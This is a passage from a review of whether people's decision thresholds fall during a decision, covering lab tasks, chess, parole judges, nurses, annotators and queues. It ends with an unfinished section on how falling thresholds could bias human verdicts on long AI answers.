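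| | Moving dots | Pigeons | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Many sessions over weeks | Up to six short blocks | About 50 minutes in all |
| What people could see | Noisy motion | The running total | Each piece of evidence, but no total |
| Hardest cases | No information | Weak information | No information |
| Deadline for each decision | Hidden, in the middle phase | None | None |
| Threshold | Fell | Nearly flat | Fell, especially in mixed games |

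Practice could matter, since a good falling threshold may take a long time to learn. Kira's participants did 40 sessions after their initial training, while the pigeon blocks contained at most 12 minutes of movement in total. But the people watching arrows had little practice and their thresholds still fell, so a threshold can fall without much practice.

Hidden deadlines can explain why the thresholds of Kira's participants became lower and steeper, but not why they fell at all. The thresholds were already falling in the baseline sessions, when the only limit was five seconds and nobody reached it.

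The range of difficulty is a more promising explanation. Both the dots and the mixed arrow games included trials with no information, and Malhotra and colleagues showed that such trials eventually bring the best threshold down to zero. Even the hardest pigeons were informative, so people had less reason to give up on them. However, the arrow thresholds also fell in the easy games, where every trial was informative and equally difficult, and the best threshold was flat. Malhotra's group also found an almost flat best threshold for Palmer's dots, which covered a similar range of difficulty to Kira's.

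The threshold may also depend on whether people can see their running total, which they could do only in the pigeon task. Individual arrows were visible too, so making the evidence visible does not by itself keep the threshold flat. People watching the pigeon can choose a point on the screen and wait for it to get there, which makes a constant threshold easy to maintain. Keeping the total in their heads may become increasingly tiring, or they may lose confidence in it.

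Finally, part of the difference may come from the methods. Kalburge and colleagues measured the threshold from the pigeon's position, while Kira and colleagues inferred it from response times. Their model ignores variation in the drift rate, so some of the fall in Kira's thresholds may not be real. This cannot explain the arrow results, because those researchers knew exactly which arrows each person had seen.

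### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would change these conditions one at a time while recording the evidence in all of them. In one version, people would see the pigeon, and in another they would see each of its steps as a brief arrow and have to keep track of the total themselves. Each version would have some blocks in which every trial was informative and others in which half the trials were pure chance. The same people would do all the blocks in their first hour and again after several weeks of practice. Last, a random half of the participants would get hidden deadlines, so that the other half would show the effect of practice alone.

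If the range of difficulty matters, thresholds should fall when some trials are pure chance, whether or not the pigeon is visible. If the visible total matters, thresholds should fall with the arrows and stay flat with the pigeon. If practice matters, thresholds should start to fall, or fall further, over the weeks. These causes could also work together, so that pure-chance trials might lower the threshold only after people have had enough practice to recognize them.

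The rewards would have to make a good threshold worth finding. Beforehand, the researchers should calculate the earnings from the best flat and falling thresholds and choose costs that make the difference large. They should also pay a bonus that grows with every coin.

The experiment could also test Kira's method. After several weeks, each person would have made thousands of decisions with known evidence. The researchers could estimate the threshold from the choices and response times alone, then compare it with the threshold measured from the pigeon's positions. If the method produced a falling curve for people whose measured thresholds were flat, that would cast doubt on the falling thresholds it found with moving dots.

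## Whether the findings extend to decisions that take minutes

Nearly all the experiments so far concern decisions that take a second or two. In a slower decision, a person has more time to notice that more evidence isn't helping, so a falling threshold might matter more. But the models' assumptions are also less likely to hold for slower decisions, and few studies of them have directly compared fixed and falling thresholds.

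### From half a second to two seconds

In *Sequential sampling models with variable boundaries and non-normal noise*, Voss, Lerche and colleagues (2019) had 81 people judge whether a single character was a letter or a number. In a harder version of the task, 16 letters and numbers drifted around the screen and people judged which kind was more common. Each person did both versions twice, once aiming for speed and once for accuracy. Correct answers took 0.44 seconds on average in the fastest condition and 1.85 seconds in the slowest. Ratcliff has often advised using the diffusion model only for tasks with average response times under 1.5 seconds, so the slowest condition was just outside the model's usual range.

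The researchers expected thresholds to change more in the harder task, but found little sign of it. In the slowest condition, a fixed-threshold model with trial-to-trial variability scored best on the Bayesian information criterion, and three other fixed-threshold models came within about a point. The best version of a model whose threshold fell to zero scored 13 points worse. At that model's average settings, the threshold would have lost only about 3% of its height after 1.5 seconds of deciding. In another model, the threshold could settle early at a new height, which was higher for some people and lower for others.

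The comparison was somewhat unfair to the falling-threshold model. If the fall comes late enough, the threshold is practically fixed, so the model should fit at least as well as the fixed-threshold model before any penalty for its extra parameter. It fitted worse, which suggests that the search missed the best parameter values for some people. Each condition also had only 160 trials per person.

### Decisions in traffic

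Road users often have a few seconds to decide whether to cross in front of a car or turn through a gap in traffic, and the evidence changes as the car approaches. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply evidence-accumulation models to such behavior. Ten used a falling threshold in at least one model, but only five of those also tested a fixed threshold.

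Those five studies disagree on whether a falling threshold fits better than a fixed one. In a study of pedestrians, it did. In a study of left turns, a fixed threshold could match drivers' choices, but only a falling one, combined with a changing drift rate, reproduced the pattern of response times. Two other studies of drivers found that a falling threshold did not improve the fit. In the fifth study, of pedestrians, the preferred model depended on the statistical criterion.

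The threshold in these models falls as the gap closes. If the car approaches at a steady speed, this looks the same as a threshold that falls with elapsed time. But a pedestrian who accepts weaker evidence because the gap is about to close is responding to a visible deadline, and may not be growing impatient. Two of the reviewed studies estimated a separate threshold for each traffic situation and found that people required the least evidence when the car was an intermediate time away. None of the falling thresholds in the review can reproduce that pattern.

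Most of the studies that estimated parameters pooled their participants, which could hide a falling threshold. If cautious people give most of the slow answers, those answers will be more accurate even if each person's threshold falls. The start of a decision in traffic is also hard to identify, because people can usually see an oncoming car long before they respond. One of the left-turn experiments avoided this problem by making the car appear when the driver stopped at the line.

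### Choices between uncertain payoffs

The economists Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, worked out how fast a threshold should fall when people don't know how much better one option is than the other. Their assumptions match the earlier example of the two lunches, in which differences in value have a variance of s². If each unit of time costs c, their approximation to the best threshold becomes, in the notation used here,

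b(t) ≈ 1 / (4c(t + 1/s²))

With c = 0.25 and s² = 1, the threshold is about 1 at the start, 0.5 after one unit of time and 0.2 after four. The approximation gets closer to the true optimum as time passes.

This formula isn't limited to decisions that take seconds. The threshold halves when t reaches 1/s², which is when the evidence is as informative as the person's prior knowledge of how much options vary. If evidence arrives a hundred times more slowly, the threshold takes a hundred times as long to halve. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore expect the same forces to apply to choosing an apartment. They also predict that people will take longer to choose between two apartments than between two lunches with the same difference in value, because apartments vary more in value.

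But Fudenberg and colleagues prove that any threshold, whether it rises, falls or stays flat, is optimal under some schedule of time costs. A falling threshold in a slow decision therefore supports their account only if there is a separate reason to think that the cost of time is roughly constant.

Bhui (2019) tested the theory in *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making* with 23 students at the California Institute of Technology. The students watched dots, some moving left, some moving right, and the rest moving randomly. They chose a direction and earned money in proportion to the number of dots moving that way. When the numbers moving left and right were nearly equal, the choice was hard but made little difference to their earnings. The students knew how the numbers of dots varied. Responses took about four seconds on average and as long as 28 seconds.

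A falling threshold fitted better than a fixed one for 21 of the 23 students. For 16 of them, the best model was the approximation above, which had no more parameters than the fixed-threshold model. Both models matched the average response times and accuracy, but the fixed threshold predicted too many very slow responses. Accuracy also fell by about one percentage point for each extra second, after adjusting for the difference in the number of dots.

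This is the best support for a falling threshold in decisions of several seconds, but Bhui assumed a constant cost of time and estimated its size from the students' behavior. The models also left out variation in drift rate between trials with the same difference in dots. Such variation can make slow answers less accurate and, on nearly balanced displays, make very slow answers rarer. Bhui found the clearest shortage of slow answers on those displays, so a fixed threshold with varying drift rates might explain some of the result.

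People can also take too long even if their thresholds fall. Bhui describes an experiment by Oud and colleagues in which participants chose the larger of two sets of twinkling dots and earned more when given a personal time limit. The gain was only about 15 cents on average earnings of $18.29, so the students in Bhui's experiment could have been close to the best policy without following it exactly.

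### Paying for one piece of evidence at a time

Some of the oldest experiments on stopping are also among the slowest. Participants buy evidence one piece at a time, so researchers know exactly how much each person had when they stopped. *Psychological Models of Deferred Decision Making* (Busemeyer and Rapoport, 1988) reports two such experiments, in which nine people diagnosed imaginary patients. Each patient had one of two diseases, and each test pointed to the right disease 65% of the time. People could buy as many tests as they liked, and a wrong diagnosis cost them 25 cents in the first experiment and 20 in the second. A session of 75 patients took about 45 minutes, or 36 seconds per patient, and each person did 15 sessions per experiment.

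When every test cost the same, the best policy was to stop once the results favored one answer by a fixed number of tests, four in the first experiment and three in the second. But people accepted smaller leads as they ran more tests on a patient. In the second experiment, they stopped about 10% of the time after the first two tests agreed. If they continued, and the third test disagreed but the fourth restored the lead to two, they stopped about 38% of the time. Thresholds that varied only between patients could not produce this, because anyone who required a lead of two for that patient would have stopped after the second test.

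Forgetting is a poor explanation because participants in the second experiment saw the exact number of positive and negative results before every choice. Busemeyer and Rapoport also describe an earlier experiment in which Pitz and colleagues (1969) gave one group physical counters and had another keep track mentally. The two groups were equally willing to stop with no lead after a long series of mixed results.

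People almost never stopped when the first four tests were evenly split, and when they stopped with one disease ahead, they chose it more than 99% of the time, so they were not guessing at random out of boredom.

The order of the results also mattered. In the second experiment, people stopped about 43% of the time when the first of four tests disagreed with the other three, but only about 7% of the time when the last one did, although the lead was two in both cases. Some of this difference comes from selection, because people who saw three matching tests first had already continued with a lead of three and so were unlikely to stop at two. Busemeyer and Rapoport nevertheless conclude that the lead and the number of tests are not enough to predict when someone will stop.

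They favor a "myopic" rule, in which people stop once the expected loss from deciding is no more than the total cost of the tests so far plus the next one. Each test cost a quarter of a cent and each error 25 cents, so someone following this rule would accept a 10% chance of error after nine tests and a 20% chance after nineteen. Money already spent should not affect the choice, but the screen showed people how much they had spent on the current patient, which may have encouraged them to consider it.

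Another older experiment fits this explanation. Pitz and Barrett gave people free samples of different sizes that favored one answer equally strongly. If seeing more evidence lowered the threshold, people with larger free samples should have bought less evidence afterwards, but sample size made little difference. The threshold may therefore fall as people spend money or effort, rather than as they see more evidence.

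People also responded to changes in price. In the first experiment, they stopped after several tests with a lead of at most one for 7% of patients when the price was constant and for 29% when it doubled with each test. Boehm and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that people roughly follow the best policy when costs rise and purchases are limited. *Increased decision thresholds enhance information gathering performance in juvenile Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder (OCD)* gives a similar explanation for falling thresholds in a card-sampling task. In its model, the threshold falls partly because the cards will run out and partly because each further card seems more costly.

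### Thinking time in chess

Professional chess provides data on decisions that take minutes. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, analyzed 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament games between strong players. They excluded each player's first fifteen moves, which players often memorize. The remaining moves took 2.7 minutes on average, and the longest took over an hour. According to a chess program much stronger than any human, players chose the best available move 57% of the time.

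Players tended to make worse moves when they thought longer. Among moves by the same player in the same game, each extra minute of thought was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of finding the best move. The difference was 1.6 points after adjusting for the time left on the clock and for difficulty, measured by how many positions the program had to search and how much better the best move was than the second best.

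Sunde and colleagues argue that players move quickly when the best move is clear or when they happen to understand the position early. Slow moves therefore come mostly from positions that the player finds difficult, and this difficulty outweighs the benefit of thinking longer. They do not conclude that thinking makes players worse. They consider the results consistent with the theory of Fudenberg and colleagues, in which the threshold falls.

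The results are equally consistent with a fixed threshold, under which slower decisions are also worse when easy and hard cases are mixed. The adjustments for difficulty do not rule this out, because a position that is easy for a computer may be hard for a person. Sunde and colleagues did not fit a threshold model, and the clock does not record how strongly a player favored a move at different points during a turn.

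Chess players have a good reason to lower their threshold during a move, because each minute they use leaves less time for the rest of the game and makes the next minute more valuable. Players with ten fewer minutes left moved about one minute sooner, but they could have done this by setting a lower threshold at the start of the move and keeping it constant as they thought.

| Task | Typical decision time | Models compared | Result |
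|---|---|---|---|
| Judging letters and numbers (Voss and colleagues) | 0.4 to 1.8 seconds | Fixed and changing thresholds, with ordinary or jumpy noise | Little sign of a fall |
| Crossing, turning and overtaking (Bontje and colleagues) | A few seconds | Fixed thresholds and ones that fall as the gap closes | Mixed |
| Dots with different payoffs (Bhui) | 4 seconds | One fixed and two falling thresholds | Falling fitted 21 of 23 people better |
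| Buying medical tests (Busemeyer and Rapoport) | About half a minute | Constant lead and several other stopping rules | People accepted smaller leads later |
| Chess moves (Sunde and colleagues) | 2.7 minutes | None | Slower moves were worse |

The tasks in the table differ in too many other ways for us to conclude that thresholds fall more in slower decisions. For example, people paid for evidence in only one of them. The purchase experiments are the most convincing, because the researchers could see the evidence and didn't have to infer it from response times. They show that people can require less evidence as a decision goes on over tens of seconds, but there is no comparable test for decisions that take minutes.

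### How longer decisions break the models' assumptions

In most laboratory tasks, the experimenter controls what the person sees, but in a longer decision the person usually chooses what to examine next and may start with whatever seems most informative. The drift rate then declines as they move on to less useful material. Suppose it drops from 1 to 0.5 partway through, while the noise and a threshold of 1 stay the same. The earliest answers are right 88% of the time, but answers given long after the drop are right only 73% of the time, as if the threshold had halved. Response times can still distinguish the two explanations, because a lower drift rate produces more very slow responses and a falling threshold produces fewer. The drop in drift rate also mimics a falling threshold only if the person gives weak late evidence as much weight as strong early evidence. If they discount the late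 evidence properly, a fixed threshold produces the same accuracy throughout.

The pieces of evidence also overlap. A chess player may find three objections to a move that all depend on the same weak pawn. Busemeyer and Rapoport acknowledge that real evidence is often dependent in this way, but chose to study independent tests first. If the errors in any two pieces of evidence have a correlation of 0.2, five pieces are worth about 2.8 independent ones, and twenty are worth only 4.2. Someone who counts each piece in full will be overconfident in long decisions, and their late answers will be less accurate than a fixed threshold would normally produce, which can look like a falling threshold. If instead the person discounts repetition but the researcher counts every piece in full, the person will seem to demand more evidence as time passes.

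Forgetting can look like a falling threshold when the researcher counts evidence that the person has forgotten. Suppose each new point reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a quarter, and the person stops when the remembered lead reaches two. If the first three points all favor A, the person stops after the third. But if the points arrive in the order A, A, B, A, A, B, B, B, B, the person stops only at the ninth and chooses B, with a true lead of just one. The required lead seems to have fallen from three to one, although the threshold on remembered evidence stayed at two. Displaying a running count, as in the second purchase experiment, removes most of this ambiguity.

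The effect of wandering attention depends on how much evidence the person still takes in. If they stop thinking about the decision, time passes but no evidence accumulates. They answer later but no less accurately, which can hide a falling threshold. If they are still partly attending, the drift rate may drop while the noise continues. Slow decisions will then come disproportionately from periods of poor attention and contain more errors, as if the threshold had fallen. Bontje and colleagues describe a model of braking in which the sight of a car getting closer has less weight while the driver is looking away from the road. Accounting for these glances improved the model's fit to real crashes and near-crashes.

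Finally, one long response time may contain several smaller decisions. Some models of steering, for example, add up the driver's error until it triggers a small correction, then start again. *Deciding Not to Decide* models people who see a series of ratings for a stock before buying or rejecting it. The totals for buying and rejecting return to zero at each new rating, and a third total represents a hidden decision not to choose yet. The thresholds also fall from one rating to the next.

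A series of small decisions can look like one decision with a falling threshold, even if the threshold for each small decision is fixed. With no drift, about 3% of single decisions take more than three times the average. If each response time is the sum of four such decisions, fewer than 0.1% of responses take more than three times their average, because a long delay in one decision is usually offset by shorter times in the others. A researcher who treated the total as a single decision would see too few slow responses for a fixed threshold, the same pattern that favored a falling threshold in Bhui's experiment. Researchers can avoid this error by recording each choice to continue, as in the purchase experiments.

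## Tired judges and waiting queues

Tiredness and long queues can make people less careful over a session, as when a judge decides faster in the afternoon than in the morning. Such a change does not by itself show that the threshold falls during a single decision.

### Four changes that make late judgements worse

At least four changes could make late judgements worse. The judge may start every case with a lower threshold. The threshold may start as high as before but fall faster while the judge deliberates. The drift rate may drop, because a tired reader takes in less from each page. Or the judge may guess more often, without weighing the evidence.

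The table compares four changes with a rested judge who has a drift rate of 1 and a fixed threshold of 1. Each change is just large enough to lower accuracy from 88% to about 82%. The lower starting threshold is 0.75. The falling threshold drops in a straight line from 1 to 0 over two units of time. The lower drift rate is 0.75, and the guessing judge answers one case in six immediately and at random.

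| Change | Mean decision time | Right answers | Right answers among decisions that take one unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rested judge) | 0.76 | 88% | 88% |
| Lower starting threshold | 0.48 | 82% | 82% |
| Steeper fall within each decision | 0.49 | 82% | 73% |
| Lower drift rate | 0.85 | 82% | 82% |
| More guesses | 0.63 | 82% | 88% |

Counting errors cannot distinguish the four changes. Only the lower drift rate slows the judge down, so response times can identify it. A lower starting threshold and a steeper fall have almost the same effect on average time and accuracy, so only the slow decisions can distinguish them. Quick guesses don't change the accuracy of slow decisions, but a judge who deliberates for a long time and then guesses would look much like one with a falling threshold.

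The last column is harder to use when drift rates vary, because slow answers are then less accurate even with a fixed threshold. If drift rates follow a bell curve, lowering a fixed threshold reduces the log odds of being right by the same proportion at every response time. Making the threshold fall more steeply during a decision reduces them more for slow answers than for quick ones. A researcher could look for this difference by comparing quick and slow answers in the morning with those in the afternoon. This requires many cases with known right answers, which few workplaces have.

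### Laboratory studies of mental fatigue

The most direct evidence on tiredness and the threshold comes from *Strong Effort Manipulations Reduce Response Caution* (Lin, Saunders and colleagues, 2020), which reports four experiments with 686 people. Each person watched a five-minute wildlife video on one day and, on another, spent 5 to 20 minutes keeping separate counts of large and small squares that flashed on a screen. The counting task became harder whenever they got it right. After each activity, they did a quick test in which they named the color of printed words, such as "red" printed in blue. People rated their mental fatigue at 4.9 on a seven-point scale after counting and 2.1 after the video.

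Across the four experiments, the fitted threshold was about 0.15 standard deviations lower after the counting task. The data favored a lower threshold by 29 to 1 and an unchanged drift rate by about 17 to 1. Lin and colleagues conclude that tired people become less willing to make an effort but process information as well as before.

The separate experiments agree less well. The threshold dropped most after 5 minutes of counting, by 0.32 standard deviations, and least after 15 minutes, by 0.08. If tiredness were the cause, longer work should have had a larger effect. But the experiments differed in more than length, since students did the longer tasks in a laboratory and online workers did the shorter ones at home. The researchers also fitted a model that keeps the threshold fixed within each decision, so a steeper fall during decisions would also have appeared as a lower threshold.

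People can also speed up after long work. In *The Neuro Patterns Prior to Error Responses in Long-Lasting Working Memory Task*, participants worked on a memory task for 80 minutes. Their error rate rose from 12.7% to 18.4%, while their average time for a right answer fell from 626 to 537 milliseconds. A lower drift rate alone would have slowed them down. Errors were initially 139 milliseconds slower than right answers, but only 63 milliseconds slower once people were tired. A threshold that falls more steeply should concentrate errors among the slow answers, so the smaller gap fits a lower starting threshold or more quick guesses somewhat better.

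Practice may account for some of the speed-up. In *Differential effects of prolonged work on performance measures in self-paced speed tests*, Steinborn, Flehmig and colleagues (2010) had people do mental arithmetic for about 50 minutes, twice within a week. People got faster, especially in the first session, and their speed became more variable in both sessions. The researchers attribute the faster work to practice and the variability to fatigue. Practice could explain why someone works faster at the end of the day, but it would not explain extra errors.

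Tiredness may lower the drift rate in other tasks. In *Mental Fatigue Modulates Dynamic Adaptation to Perceptual Demand in Speeded Detection*, people became worse at detecting signals over 24 minutes, particularly faint ones. Either a lower drift rate or a lower threshold would explain this loss of sensitivity, because accuracy depends on the product of the two. People's "criterion" did not change, but the study uses that word for a leaning towards one answer, which can stay the same even if a person requires less evidence.

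The laboratory experiments give some evidence that the decision threshold is lower after hard mental work, but the effect is small when researchers estimate it directly. None of the experiments shows that the threshold also falls more steeply during a decision.

### The parole judges

In the best-known study of tired judges, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on prisoners' requests, mostly for parole. The judges heard about 23 cases a day, for six minutes each, and two meal breaks divided the day into three sessions. At the start of a session they granted about 65% of requests. The share fell to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

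Danziger and colleagues suggest that repeated decisions tire judges, who then fall back on the easy option of leaving the prisoner where he is. Favorable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavorable ones, and their written verdicts were almost twice as long, which supports the idea that refusing a request is easier.

A lower threshold could have this effect if the judges expected to refuse most requests, and they refused 64% overall. At that rate, a judge who needed to be only 64% sure could refuse every request without hearing it, while one who needed to be 90% sure would have to listen to the case. Lowering the threshold therefore gives prior expectations more influence, even if the threshold stays constant during each hearing. The data cannot show whether late rulings were worse, because nobody knows which prisoners should have been released.

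The order of the cases may also explain the pattern. Glöckner (2016) recounts in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and found that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole. Danziger's group replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation, but Glöckner points out that the group did not report whether the decline was as large as before.

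Glöckner also objects that a judge who wants lunch soon may avoid starting a case that looks long. Favorable rulings take longer, so the cases that fit in before the break will mostly be refusals, and the postponed case will open the next session. He simulated a judge who made no errors and heard cases in random order, using the durations that Danziger's group reported. With five minutes left, 46% of the unfavorable cases would fit but only 12% of the favorable ones. Since 36% of requests succeed overall, only about 13% of the cases that fit would be favorable. The simulated approval rate fell towards zero during each session and jumped after each break, much as in the real data.

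This explanation requires someone to guess how long the next case will take. According to Danziger's group, judges learned the details only when the prisoner appeared, though a thick file or a familiar lawyer might have been a clue. When Glöckner removed this foresight from his simulation, the decline disappeared. A smaller decline, of roughly 15%, returned when he dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original study had done for its graph, and made each ruling slightly more likely to match the one before.

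Tiredness may still have had an effect, but the objections make the size of the decline poor evidence for it. Glöckner measures the effect using the drop from 65% to about 5%, which is nearly two standard deviations. The laboratory estimates he cites for mental depletion are at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

### Nurses on a medical advice line

Many later studies of tired professionals also use time to infer fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* reports that researchers frequently link worse decisions to later hours. In medicine, the supposedly easy option is often to act. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* describes earlier work in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on. Because the easy option may be either refusing parole or granting a prescription, researchers can attribute many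 different trends to fatigue after seeing the data.

In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by registering their predictions and methods in advance. They studied a Swedish telephone service where nurses rate how urgently callers need care. The dataset covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, though the main tests used between 2,779 and 9,648 calls each.

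The best comparison came from the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped. Morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while afternoon nurses had worked for about half an hour and taken four. Both groups received calls from the same pool in a nearly random order, so the tired nurses did not get harder cases.

The researchers expected tired nurses to give higher urgency ratings and to choose the rating they usually gave that type of call more often, but neither difference was clear. Their urgency ratings were only 0.05 standard deviations higher, and their odds of choosing their usual rating were 7% higher, with plausible values from 6% lower to 20% higher. In a second comparison, nurses gave slightly lower ratings when approaching a break after a run of calls than they did after it. All four tests favored no effect by more than 22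 to 1.

The share of calls that nurses rated as needing immediate care rose over the day, from 14.8% at around 8 in the morning to 19.3% at around 6 in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this rise probably reflects who calls at those hours and when local clinics are open.

This is strong evidence against large shifts in professional judgement during an ordinary working day, but weaker evidence about the threshold. The researchers designed the tests to find effects of about 0.2 standard deviations, and a slightly lower threshold, like the one in Lin's experiments, might change the ratings by much less. They also did not know the right rating for each call. A nurse who required less evidence might overrate some callers and underrate others, leaving the average unchanged. The nurses also used software that guided them through each patient's symptoms, which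 may have kept their questioning thorough when they were tired.

### Annotators over many sessions

Two recent studies followed people who label or compare texts for AI research. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students classified tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. They worked through seven batches of 500 tweets over ten weeks. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

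The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The researchers call this autopilot, which corresponds to more guesses in the table. But labels drawn at random in the proportions of the final dataset would form runs averaging about 1.6, so a batch with more neutral tweets could lengthen the runs without any loss of attention.

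The timings don't fit the idea that the students agreed less simply because they rushed, either. The typical gap between labels shrank from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the largest speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth batches, after the pace had levelled off. The students also spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed about than on the others.

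Agreement was instead closely related to how far apart in time the students labeled the same tweet. It was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share a context and similar energy levels. The students could not see each other's labels, but they may also have been sitting together and talking. In later batches their schedules diverged as tests and deadlines approached, so agreement could have fallen even if nobody's threshold had changed.

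The other study is closer to the task of comparing two AI answers. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared 60 pairs of short stories written by language models. For each pair, they chose the better story overall and on five qualities, including empathy and narrative complexity. The median time per pair was 5.2 minutes, though individual medians ranged from under two minutes to seven. The researchers plotted each student's times in sequence and found that the pace stayed stable. Three students reported fatigue, and one of them said it would have changed their judgements.

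A stable pace is some evidence against growing haste, but a drop in drift rate can hide the effect of a lower threshold on decision time. If a tired reader's drift rate drops from 1 to 0.75 and their threshold from 1 to 0.94, their mean decision time stays at 0.76 while their accuracy falls from 88% to 80%. The story study could not detect such a fall, because there was no right answer and the readers agreed little more often than chance. Reading two stories of about 500 words each takes around four minutes at an ordinary speed, which left little time for a lower threshold to shorten. The students also spread the work over seven days, so the study has little bearing on one long sitting.

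### A queue as a higher cost of each minute

If five people are waiting, each extra minute on the current case delays all five. If ten are waiting, the same minute causes twice as much delay. A judge who cares about those delays should therefore treat each minute as more expensive when the queue is longer. With a drift rate of 1 and equally difficult cases, the formula for the best fixed threshold gives:

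| Cost per unit of time | Best threshold | Right answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.34 | 94% | 1.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 87% | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 75% | 0.29 |

So a longer queue predicts a lower starting threshold. Because the cost is the same in every minute of the case, it gives the judge no reason to lower the threshold further while deliberating. If difficulty varies, the best threshold may fall over time anyway, but a higher constant cost mainly lowers the whole curve. In the approximation by Fudenberg and colleagues, for example, doubling the cost halves the threshold at every moment.

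A steeper fall in the threshold makes sense if taking more time becomes more harmful during the case. This could happen if more people join the queue while the judge is reading, or if closing time is near. The hidden deadlines in Kira's experiment put people in a similar position, and their thresholds became lower and fell more steeply.

A long enough queue can also justify guessing. The judge has to open a case and find the relevant pages before seeing any evidence. At a cost of 0.1, guessing is better than weighing the evidence, even with the best threshold, if this preparation takes more than about 3.2 units of time. At a cost of 0.4, the limit is only 0.35. These comparisons keep the drift rate the same, although a queue might lower it by distracting the judge or encouraging them to skim.

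The prediction depends on why the judge cares about the queue. A worker who is paid per case and never runs out of cases gives up the same income with each extra minute, whether ten cases are waiting or a thousand. When someone is clearing a fixed pile for people who are waiting, each extra minute delays fewer people as the pile shrinks, so they should become more careful towards the end. Tiredness should make them less careful. Andersson and colleagues describe both the queue and tiredness as raising the cost of information, so either could lower the starting threshold, and a researcher would need to know how each changed over the session to tell them apart.

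Evidence from busy workplaces is hard to interpret because the cases change along with the workload. *Barriers to Protocol Adherence in Emergency Departments* concludes that overcrowding and long shifts may make clinicians rely more on intuition and follow protocols less closely. A lower threshold could explain this, but interruptions and multitasking could also lower the drift rate, and a crowded department may have sicker patients.

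Data from the Swedish advice line allow a rough comparison of busier and quieter shifts. Before their main study, Andersson and colleagues collected pilot data in the autumns of 2019 and 2020, the second of which was unusually busy because of the pandemic. Nurses took about 25 calls in a typical shift then, compared with 21 in the later data. The median call lasted 6.3 minutes instead of 6.6, and the average gap between calls was 4.3 minutes instead of 4.8. Nurses therefore handled about a fifth more calls while shortening the typical call by only about 5%, so quicker judgements did not account for most of the extra work. However, callers in a pandemic have different problems, and the researchers did not measure how many people were waiting or whether the ratings were right.

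A stronger test would vary the queue length at random and include some cases with known answers. If a longer queue lowers only the starting threshold, people should answer faster, and their log odds of being right should shrink by the same proportion for quick and slow answers. If it also makes the threshold fall more steeply within each case, the proportional drop should be larger for slow answers.

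## What a falling threshold would do to verdicts on long AI answers

No published study appears to have measured the threshold of people judging long AI answers. The closest is *A race to belief* (2025), which fitted a diffusion model to people's choices between an AI and a human as a source of information. The estimated threshold was 2.94 for questions of knowledge and 3.37 for social matters, so people needed slightly more evidence in the social cases. But they were deciding whom to trust rather than checking a long text, and the model held the threshold constant within each situation. Any account of how a falling threshold affects verdicts on AI answers is therefore inferred from other tasks, and the thresholds in the examples below are invented.

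### Slow verdicts on hard comparisons

Suppose a rater compares two long answers of similar quality, so the drift rate towards the better one is only 0.5. The rater's threshold starts at 1.5 and falls in a straight line to 0.5 over ten minutes. The formula for accuracy by response time gives the third column of the table. The last column shows accuracy for an easy pair with a drift rate of 2.

| Time of the verdict | Threshold | Right on a hard pair | Right on an easy pair |
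|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 1.5 | 82% | 99.8% |
| 2.5 minutes | 1.25 | 78% | 99% |
| 5 minutes | 1 | 73% | 98% |
| 7.5 minutes | 0.75 | 68% | 95% |
| 10 minutes | 0.5 | 62% | 88% |

On the hard pair, the odds that a verdict is right are about 4.5 to 1 for the earliest verdicts and about 1.6 to 1 for the latest. Three late verdicts that agree provide about as much evidence as one early verdict, if the raters' errors are independent. This difference is lost when every verdict in a dataset has equal weight.

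The falling threshold does little harm to verdicts on easy pairs, because raters decide nearly all of them early. But hard pairs are common when both models are strong. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports agreement of 0.07 between readers of closely matched stories, on a scale where 0 is chance. An earlier study with the same scoring guide and larger differences in quality found about 0.72.

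Low agreement can also mean that raters have no real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often produce a rating just because someone asked for one. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A rater with no preference has a drift rate of zero, so a falling threshold saves time without doing harm. A falling threshold does harm only if the rater could have found a real difference by reading on.

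### When doubt ends in approval

Many people who check AI output judge a single answer and either approve or reject it. They usually approve it if they find nothing wrong. Their threshold for approval may fall while their threshold for rejection stays high, because they need a reason to reject an answer.

Let R be the evidence a reader needs to reject an answer and A the evidence they need to approve it. If the answer contains an error and the evidence drifts towards rejection at rate v, a reader who starts with no leaning approves it with probability

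(1 − exp(−2vR)) / (exp(2vA) − exp(−2vR))

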